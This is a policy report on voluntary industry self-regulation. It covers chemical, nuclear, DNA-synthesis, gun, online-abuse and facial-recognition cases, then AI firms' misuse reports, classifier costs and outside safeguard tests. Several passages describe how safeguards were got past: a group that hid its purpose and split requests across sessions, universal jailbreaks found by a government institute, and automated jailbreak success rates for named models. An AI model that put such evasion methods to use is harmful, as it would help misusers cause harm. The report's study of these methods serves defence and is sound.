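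Certification doesn't seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, although an earlier version of the work had pointed to a reduction. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

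One likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices, and a company could have good procedures and complete records while releasing as much pollution as before. The certificates may also have come too late, because by 2002 government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation as one feature of effective programmes, alongside pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation. The certification results suggest that evaluation achieves little without such pressure.

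Membership may even have reduced that pressure. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that federal safety inspectors carried out fewer planned inspections at members' plants and may have been more lenient during them. Inspecting safer plants less often would free inspectors to spend time elsewhere, but members were no longer clearly safer after the mid-1990s. Some companies may therefore have received lighter supervision while doing little more than paying a membership fee.

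### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 part of the radioactive core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told the heads of other nuclear utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain that this fear was realistic because electricity can come from other sources, so a government can close every nuclear plant after one accident. Banks have less to fear from each other's recklessness because governments consider the financial sector essential.

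The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit body that they fund. The institute regularly sends teams of about 20 inspectors to nuclear sites and reports to the company that runs each plant, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. It also presents a grade for every plant at a conference of utility chief executives, so an executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face peers whose businesses that plant could ruin.

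Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, adds that the inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. He writes that membership was voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside the institute could hardly have obtained insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, also made the operators, in effect, insure one another. Friedman's proposal that frontier AI firms cover each other's unpaid damages would create a similar financial tie.

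The institute also had a severe penalty available, though it rarely used it. It could give its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which could then inspect the plant itself and shut it down. King and Lenox report that the institute did this twice. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

The commission was not always an intimidating partner. According to the American Nuclear Society, it had long believed that it should "regulate power plants not people", because close control of management might weaken a company's sense of responsibility for safety. After Three Mile Island it began to examine management, and the industry resisted. In the mid-1980s the commission deferred to the institute on these matters, according to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a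 group that investigates government failures, quotes a commission official's complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

### How much credit the institute deserves

American nuclear plants became much more reliable. Taylor and Wolak measure this with the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces in a year as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. The average rose from under 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. No American nuclear plant had a major accident between Three Mile Island and their paper. They consider the institute a major cause of these improvements. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a book about the industry after the accident, also treats the industry's self-regulation as a success.

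The capacity factor is only indirect evidence of safety. A plant that breaks down less often is probably better run, but it also earns its owner more money, so owners had a reason to reduce breakdowns even without the institute. The data also begin several years before the institute existed, and Taylor and Wolak acknowledge that people have offered several explanations for the rise.

Severe accidents measure safety more directly, but they are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. POGO quotes a statement that the commission put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. Even if the risk had never fallen from that level, the industry would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting through the 33 years from 1979 to 2012 without a severe accident.

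The institute's own effect is also difficult to isolate. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms usually join such programmes at the same time, so researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The institute also began work just as the regulator became stricter and every utility was learning from Three Mile Island. The case for the institute rests mainly on Rees's account of how it worked and on its strong incentives. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a comparison like King and Lenox's would be.

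### Differences between the two programmes

| | Responsible Care before certification | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 1,500 in the industry, of which about a tenth were members | Far fewer, with inspections at every plant |
| Rivalry for customers | Ordinary commercial competition | Little, with revenues set by regulators |
| Effect of one firm's disaster on the others | Worse reputation and perhaps stricter rules | Possible closure of every plant |
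| Inspection | Self-assessment, with some peer review from 1996 | Regular visits by teams of about 20 |
| Penalties | Embarrassment and, in theory, expulsion | Grades shown to other chief executives, possible loss of insurance, referral to the regulator |

These differences all favoured the institute, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can find out what each firm does and have no stake in the result. The certifiers of Responsible Care partly fit that description, but their findings seem to have had few consequences.

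The programmes also differed in who ran them. The chemical association that ran Responsible Care had been set up to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and it kept that aim. Oil drilling shows how lobbying for an industry can conflict with promoting safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling investigated the 2010 blowout that killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. It found that the American Petroleum Institute couldn't be a reliable source of safety standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

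The government had adopted many of those standards as law, so official regulation shared their weakness. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both regions. The commission recommended a separate body modelled on the nuclear institute. Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary written for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission wanted this body to supplement government regulation.

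### Limits for policing AI customers

The makers of the most capable AI models resemble the nuclear utilities in some ways. There are only a few of them, and a catastrophe involving one could bring restrictions on all. But nuclear utilities hardly competed. Their customers generally couldn't switch to a utility that spent less on safety, and regulation of their revenues limited what they could gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak warned that safety rules might have to be revised because changes in electricity markets were creating new conflicts between safety and profit, of the kind AI firms already face.

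Both programmes also dealt with firms' own operations. A reactor accident ruins the operator's plant, so the operator has a strong incentive to prevent one even without pressure from other operators. An AI firm lacks this incentive to prevent most misuse of its technology.

Preventing an accident at one nuclear plant doesn't make an accident at another more likely. Chemical companies could also make their own plants safer while most of the industry remained outside Responsible Care. But an agreement among AI firms to refuse dangerous customers has to include nearly every supplier those customers could use, because a customer refused by one firm can go to another.

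## Industry efforts to stop customers' misuse: DNA synthesis, guns, online abuse and facial recognition

Companies that make DNA to order face almost the same problem as AI firms, because a few of their customers could do enormous harm to strangers. Gun makers, websites and sellers of facial recognition have faced versions of it too. In each industry, some firms have tried to limit what their buyers or users do.

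### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send in, then post it to them. Most customers are researchers, but in 2002 scientists showed that this DNA could also be used to build a working poliovirus without a live virus to start from. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry responded. Some companies began to check orders voluntarily. Others didn't, and in 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, deliberately low-risk piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London.

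In 2009 the DNA synthesis companies disagreed about how carefully to check orders. A German group was finishing a code under which human experts would examine worrying orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then announced a method in which software alone would compare orders with a prepared list. It was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and critics pointed out that many companies already did better. Competition had started to lower the standard, but criticism led the two manufacturers to withdraw the plan within months, without any new law.

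That November the same two manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences, have an expert review possible matches, check who the customer is and keep records for eight years. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the five founders made 80 percent of all synthesised genes. The consortium has since grown to 36 companies with about 80 percent of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Recruitment therefore seems only to have kept pace with the growth of the market, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

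Some companies outside the consortium also screen. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report that argues for compulsory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened. Non-members account for a much larger share of companies than of orders. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (IFP, 2026), a guide from an American think tank, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA.

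Software for checking sequences is free, but checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost about $14 per customer and an AI-assisted check $1.18. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organisations, most of them consortium members. Most of the established members noticed a burden, often from delays while staff reviewed flagged orders, and seven organisations passed some of the burden on to customers. Many considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of supplying a dangerous sequence. But 38 of the 56 organisations they approached didn't fully take part, and careless companies may have been the least willing to talk.

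*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that as the price of DNA synthesis falls and labour costs rise, companies that screen find it harder to compete on cost with those that don't. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, add that companies that screen also risk losing customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions. These are honest customers, like those an AI firm loses by wrongly refusing their requests.

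A DNA synthesis company that skips screening has had little to fear. IFP notes that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good records. Companies' main private reason to screen is to protect the industry's shared reputation. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives fear even a near miss could be devastating if the public blamed DNA companies for it.

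### How well the screening works

A company must show that it can screen before it joins the consortium, but nobody retests it afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Only seven of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed evaluated their own procedures regularly or at random, and very few had a defined procedure for reporting suspicious customers to the police.

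In 2024 outside researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies, including 12 consortium members, were willing to supply material the researchers considered dangerous. The consortium replied that the test was misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories, and that its members had followed their procedures correctly. Both could be right, since a procedure that trusts well-known institutions will fail when someone inside one is malicious. IFP writes that several unpublished studies, done with industry and governments, have since confirmed that screening across the industry can't reliably stop a determined customer.

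IFP also modelled how the benefit of screening depends on the share of companies that do it. Raising the share from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, because criminals can still easily switch to a company that doesn't screen. The benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50 or 60 percent, and IFP's target is 80 percent. The consortium's 80 percent share of the market doesn't meet that target, because the target is a share of companies, and a criminal can choose a small one.

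In the model, screening can work even if some suppliers don't do it, provided that criminals can't tell which ones, because an attacker who guesses wrong risks a police investigation. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the companies that screen. Beal and Alexanian want nearly the opposite, a public certificate that careful companies could use to win customers. It's difficult to have both secrecy and certificates, because a certificate that helps honest buyers find careful suppliers also helps criminals avoid them. AI firms can't hide which of them are careful as easily, because a misuser can test a model's refusals in minutes, usually risking only the loss of an account.

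### From voluntary screening to American rules

The American government's 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it weaker than what companies already did. In 2024 the government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The president cancelled this rule by executive order in May 2025, within weeks of its start date, and promised a better one by August.

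The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement policy, released on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a tool that a government agency has verified. The agency will also test suppliers by trying to get round their screening. Researchers who break the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

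The policy reverses the effect of competition among suppliers to federally funded researchers. A careless supplier used to win these customers by being cheaper and quicker, but will now lose them. IFP mentions a German supplier that had already bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research money. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a company that serves only them still has little reason to pay for screening.

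Congress could close that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would order the Commerce Department to regulate the industry, and the House has a similar bill, but neither had become law by mid-November. Many scientists and technologists support a mandate, including those who signed the open letter in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Major American synthesis companies also support one. Beal and Alexanian explain that a company that has already paid for screening gains an advantage if a rule forces its rivals to pay too.

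That motive is also a reason for caution, because large companies sometimes use regulation to keep small ones out. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the risks of the American policy. Hovde and colleagues think it is unlikely in DNA synthesis, since screening tools are free and the four companies that dominate bulk production compete fiercely. A national rule could also send buyers to cheaper suppliers abroad. Hovde and colleagues would therefore apply the rule to foreign companies that sell to American customers, and Hopkins thinks access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

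Companies still disagree about what to refuse. In an exercise that Beal and Alexanian describe, an industry working group tried to classify a set of sequences as harmless or potentially dangerous. It agreed on 76.4 percent and disagreed on 5.1 percent, and the rest were too poorly studied to classify. Suppliers may lose honest customers if they refuse unclear orders and may later be fined if they fill them, so they have reason to oppose strict enforcement until someone defines which sequences to refuse. Beal and Alexanian propose a standard that openly marks the disputed sequences and doesn't penalise companies for how they handle them. Most of the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that not knowing how much screening was enough cost them more than any other aspect of screening.

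### Smith & Wesson and its dealers

By early 2000 about 30 American cities and counties had sued gun makers, many arguing that the companies supplied dealers who let guns reach criminals, and the federal government was threatening to back another suit. On 17 March Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest handgun maker, signed an agreement with the government and several of the cities to escape these lawsuits.

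Besides fitting locks to its guns, Smith & Wesson promised to sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. These dealers would complete a background check before every sale, even at gun shows. Someone who bought several handguns at once could take one home immediately but would have to wait two weeks for the rest. The company would also act against dealers whose guns turned up unusually often in crimes. The code also covered other makers' guns sold by the same dealers.

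The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, condemned the agreement. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and some dealers dropped it. Its sales reportedly fell by about 40 percent, though demand was also weaker across the industry that year. The company halted production at two factories for several weeks, and its chief executive left. In 2001 its British owner, which had bought it for more than $110 million in 1987, sold it for $15 million plus its debts. No other large gun maker signed the agreement, and it ceased to have any practical effect under Smith & Wesson's new owner and president.

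Few of the customers who left can have been criminals, and most would have passed the background check. They objected to the restraint itself, which they saw as helping gun control, and they could buy a similar pistol from a rival the same day. An AI firm's customers may find a false refusal annoying, but they rarely have a political movement to organise a boycott.

The agreement's effect on crime is unknown because dealers barely applied it. A smaller case suggests that such restraint can work. In 1999 a gun shop in Milwaukee stopped selling small, cheap handguns. The shop had sold more than half of the guns that the city's police recovered from criminals soon after their sale. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the flow of new guns to criminals in the city then fell by 44 percent. A study of one city can't rule out other causes, but evidently many of the shop's worst customers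 did not switch to another shop.

The lawsuits that had pushed Smith & Wesson into the agreement mostly came to nothing. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Smith & Wesson had agreed five years earlier to control its dealers in return for relief from lawsuits, and the act gave the whole industry much of that relief without asking for anything in return. Some exceptions remain, and in 2022 the insurers of Remington, another gun maker, paid $73 million to families of children and staff murdered at Sandy Hook school. The families had sued over how the company advertised its rifle. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a suit by Mexico against Smith & Wesson and others.

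### Shared lists of abuse images and terrorist material

Websites cooperate much more readily against images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which converts a picture into a short numerical fingerprint, or hash. The fingerprint stays almost the same if someone resizes the picture or changes its colours slightly. Child protection groups, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. A website can compare every upload with these lists without holding copies of the known images.

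Rivals have several reasons to pool such lists. Almost no honest customer wants to upload these images, so blocking them costs little revenue. Microsoft gives the software away, and a fingerprint reveals nothing about the business of the company that contributed it. Sharing also makes it harder for someone banned from one website to post the same pictures on another.

The law supports this cooperation but does not quite require it. Possessing the images is a crime almost everywhere, and American companies must report any they find. They have no general duty to search for them, partly because a court might treat a government-ordered search as a warrantless police search. Since 2025, Britain has gone further and expects many file-sharing and larger services to use the fingerprints.

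Even so, participation is very uneven. The American centre received about 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from Meta's services, while Apple made 267. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on customers' phones before they were uploaded to its online storage, but abandoned it after security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much abuse the system prevents, since many concern copies of the same picture.

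Fingerprinting detects only images that somebody has already identified, so it doesn't catch new photographs or new AI-generated images. A company needs a classifier to detect those, and classifiers make more mistakes. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

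In December 2016, while European governments were threatening to legislate, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist material. It became part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which the companies set up the next year. This cooperation is more controversial because the same video of a killing can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another. Each company decides what to do with a match, but a small company may lack the staff to look closely and may simply delete the material.

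Outsiders can't freely inspect the database, so a journalist or campaigner whose video is in it by mistake may never learn why several websites removed it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels", because companies that ought to compete make hidden decisions together. YouTube showed the danger of removing too much in 2017, when it deleted thousands of videos that documented the war in Syria, though its own software was responsible and not the shared database.

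The database can also miss a great deal. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, while users kept altering it to avoid detection. The forum then became an independent organisation with a plan for responding to attacks. The companies no longer act only by choice, because since 2022 European law has required websites to remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order.

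### Facial recognition for the police

Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. Askell and colleagues cite it as an example of a firm that would prefer to prevent misuse but can't expect to recover the cost of its safeguards. No national law followed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced their own limits on the technology within a four-day period.

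| Company | Pledge in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million for a British government biometrics system that was to include face matching. IBM denied that this broke its pledge. |
| Amazon | To suspend police use of its Rekognition software for one year | It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. The Justice Department later listed an FBI project that used Rekognition, which Amazon said did not breach the ban. |
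| Microsoft | Not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it | It kept the ban, and in 2024 extended it to the OpenAI models that it hosts for customers. |

The pledges lasted better than the Smith & Wesson agreement, probably because the companies gave up little by making them. None of the three depended on police customers, and IBM had only a small facial recognition business to give up. Their staff and much of the public supported the decision. The disputes over IBM and Amazon were about what the pledges covered, since each company had set the scope of its own pledge and could interpret it as it chose.

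Police forces could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Clearview, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. There is no good measure of how many searches the pledges prevented, but the number is probably small because the firms that made them were not the main suppliers.

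The reasons for concern about facial recognition remained. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, cites government tests of nearly 200 facial recognition programs. Almost all of them made far more false matches for some groups of people than for others. The paper adds that American police can buy such software without any regulation, and that several Black men have been wrongfully arrested as a result. Local and state laws have had some effect where they exist. Several cities have banned police use, and a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law led Clearview in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies across the country.

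### Has self-policing ever been enough?

Aidinoff and Kaiser argue more broadly, from three historical cases, that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough" to earn lasting public trust. In one, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Some refused, and when some journals did hold papers back, Soviet physicists noticed the gap in publications and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

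In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT have their laboratories, then held months of public hearings and added inspections and a biohazard committee, so this wasn't purely the triumph of self-regulation that many people remember. Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology, so the stricter rules evidently didn't drive the industry away. In the third case, the lie detector, courts kept the results out of most trials, but nobody controlled its use elsewhere, and by the early 1980s American employers were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants and staff.

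Three cases are too few to support "never", and Aidinoff and Kaiser themselves write later in the essay that voluntary pauses have "rarely, if ever" been sufficient. Their examples also concern scientists and inventors more than companies that could lose customers, and a loss of public trust isn't the same as harm. The nuclear case is partly evidence against outside control, because the American government later used secrecy rules to silence critics and the Soviet Union built a bomb anyway.

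DNA synthesis is stronger evidence for their view. Its leading companies wanted to screen orders, agreed on a method and used it for 17 years, yet a substantial share of orders still goes unscreened. The lists of child abuse images are the strongest evidence against it, because companies built them without any government ordering them to. But criminal law had already settled what the companies should block and what they must report. The nuclear operators' institute could also call on a government regulator.

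Voluntary work was still useful in these cases. The American policy of 2026 requires DNA suppliers to check sequences, verify customers and keep records for eight years, all of which consortium members had promised to do in 2009. Lawmakers could copy a system that companies had already shown could work.

### When restraint lasted

Firms have kept up their restrictions longest where they lost little by them. Websites lose almost no legitimate business when they block known abuse images, and Microsoft could do without police departments as customers. Smith & Wesson asked much more of its ordinary customers, who could punish it immediately. DNA synthesis companies are in between, because screening delays some legitimate researchers, but few researchers object to it on principle.

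Careful firms were also safer when someone outside the industry imposed financial costs on careless ones. American research funders are now doing this for DNA synthesis by refusing to pay for purchases from uncertified suppliers. Congress did the reverse for guns. Lawsuits had given every gun maker a reason to watch its dealers, but a 2005 law removed most of that reason just when a maker willing to try again would have needed it.

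Industry restraint helped the public least when the suppliers that misusers would choose did not take part. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft mostly kept their promises on facial recognition, but the police bought from specialist firms. Restraint by the Milwaukee gun shop helped more because the shop had sold so many of the city's crime guns. As with the pharmacies, a few suppliers can matter more than the rest of the market.

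As in these other industries, some kinds of AI misuse are easier for rival firms to block together than others. Rivals can easily agree to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because the law is clear and honest customers lose nothing. Dangerous biology is harder and more like DNA screening, because it is unclear which requests to refuse and legitimate researchers may make some of the risky ones. Fraud and hacking are harder still, because neither firms nor lawmakers have an agreed list of what to block.

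These four industries are well-known examples chosen for their resemblance to AI, not a random sample. Boycotts and public pledges attract attention, but companies that quietly refuse bad customers for decades leave few records, as do industries that never tried to stop misuse. The cases also differ in more ways than there are cases, so the conditions that seem to have mattered here may not determine what happens in AI.

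## What AI firms do now: enforcement reports, outside tests and rankings

The leading AI firms do police misuse, and several regularly publish reports on what they catch. These reports are the main source of information on kinds of misuse, but each firm decides what to count and what to disclose. Outside tests and rankings are narrower, but they allow some comparison between firms.

### What the firms report catching

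Anthropic sorts the misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas: hacking, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of its models. The conventional weapons category was new. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but by then the group had built a simulator that runs without Claude.

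Anthropic found most of its cases through its own investigations. A classifier's alert started the chikungunya investigation. A case in Kenya began with a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed that someone who had misused its service had returned to it. Anthropic then found an account producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans.

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) dates the first of these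 articles to July 2025 and the last to October 2026, so the campaign was still running in the month OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI tends to count networks of linked accounts, and by October 2025 it had reported breaking up more than 40 since February 2024.

Google and Microsoft write about attackers more generally. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way of breaking into software through a flaw its maker doesn't know about. Google thinks it may have prevented a large attack by finding the exploit first. It polices its own Gemini models with classifiers, protections built into the model and account closures. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats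 with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the threat alongside a Google security product.

The ten main findings in Microsoft's (2026) annual security report are mostly about attacks on organisations, with little about how Microsoft polices its own AI services. One finding is that attackers steal access to AI systems. Microsoft had already sued one group for this in December 2024. The group used stolen customer credentials to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and resold the access to people who made, among other things, sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company publicly named four of the people it accused.

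### What the totals measure

Anthropic publishes more comparable figures for two halves of 2025. The table combines those in Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Items reported as child sexual abuse material | 613 | 5,005 |

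Bans more than doubled, but the increase could reflect more misuse, more customers or better detection. A few operations can also account for many bans. For example, Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude and collect the answers.

A change in detection methods probably explains part of the eightfold rise in reports of child abuse material. In the first half of the year, Anthropic compared uploads with fingerprints of known images. By the end of the year, it was also using classifiers, which can detect new images. Reports can therefore rise because a firm is policing better, even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

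Comparing totals between firms is even less informative. OpenAI reported about 75,000 items of child abuse material in the first half of 2025, roughly 120 times as many as Anthropic. But OpenAI had far more consumers and, unlike Claude, its service let them make and edit pictures, so the two totals don't show which firm was more diligent.

About 3 percent of appeals against bans succeeded in each period. This rate is weak evidence that few bans were mistakes, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and an honest user who loses an account may sign up with a competitor instead of appealing.

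In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked more closely at 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six.

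Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which leaves out hackers who revealed little. The study is therefore better evidence of what known attackers do with Claude than of how many attackers there are.

### Misuse that the firms miss

These reports cannot show how much misuse the firms missed. Some misuse looks like ordinary requests. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong so that Russian customers, probably including the defence industry, could get European goods despite trade controls. He needed price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which thousands of honest businesses also ask for every day.

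Anthropic sometimes searches for misuse within a particular group of users. In one search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Such a search gives a better idea of what the usual alarms miss, but it finds only users whose connections Anthropic can trace.

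Firms could estimate the total with a method from wildlife biology. Suppose two firms investigate criminal groups that use both their services. One finds 40 groups, the other finds 30, and ten are on both lists. The second firm found a quarter of the first firm's groups, so its 30 are probably about a quarter of all the groups, which would make the total about 120. Together the firms know of 60, so they have missed about 60 more. The true number missed would probably be higher, because clumsy groups are likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither. The firms would also have to compare their lists before exchanging tips, since a tip like OpenAI's about Kenya puts the same group on both lists.

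### The falling cost of a misuse classifier

Firms publish little about what it takes to police misuse. The most detailed figures are for classifiers Anthropic developed mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Before the first release, 183 outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a technique that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

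Anthropic described an improved version of the classifiers in early 2025. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and made it refuse another 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new system that added only about 1 percent to computing costs and wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first test needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It examines every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, so a false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing time instead of blocking a customer's request. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system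 and found one serious weakness.

On these figures, a firm that spends $1 billion a year running its models would spend about $10 million a year on the classifiers instead of $237 million. It would wrongly refuse 500 of every million ordinary requests instead of 3,800. As in the earlier two-firm example, a saving this large can lead a firm to police misuse even if its rival doesn't.

The figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product and cover a narrow subject that few customers ask about. Anthropic has since given its Claude Fable 5 model broader safeguards, which restrict many biology questions that honest researchers also ask. False refusals are therefore probably more common among biologists than the average suggests. Classifiers also do little to reduce the cost of investigating fraud.

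### Outside tests of harmful requests

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of many leading models. Its specialists look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found one for every system it had tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply for some of them. Experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

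This is good evidence that firms can improve their safeguards quickly when they try. The institute also found that protection varied greatly between firms and between kinds of misuse, and that more capable models weren't reliably better protected. But it didn't name the firms, so its results put little pressure on those with weaker safeguards and don't help customers choose a careful supplier.

Other testers do name firms. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, which sells network security, tried 50 harmful requests from a standard collection on six models, using an automated method to bypass the models' safeguards.

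| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 86% |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 26% |

With only 50 requests, the difference between the two best models could easily be chance, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is too large for that. OpenAI sold one model that resisted most of the attacks and another that resisted few, so a test of one model is weak evidence about a firm as a whole.

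In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar weakness in a later DeepSeek model. When its testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. The centre has an interest in showing that Chinese models are worse, but its result agrees with Cisco's.

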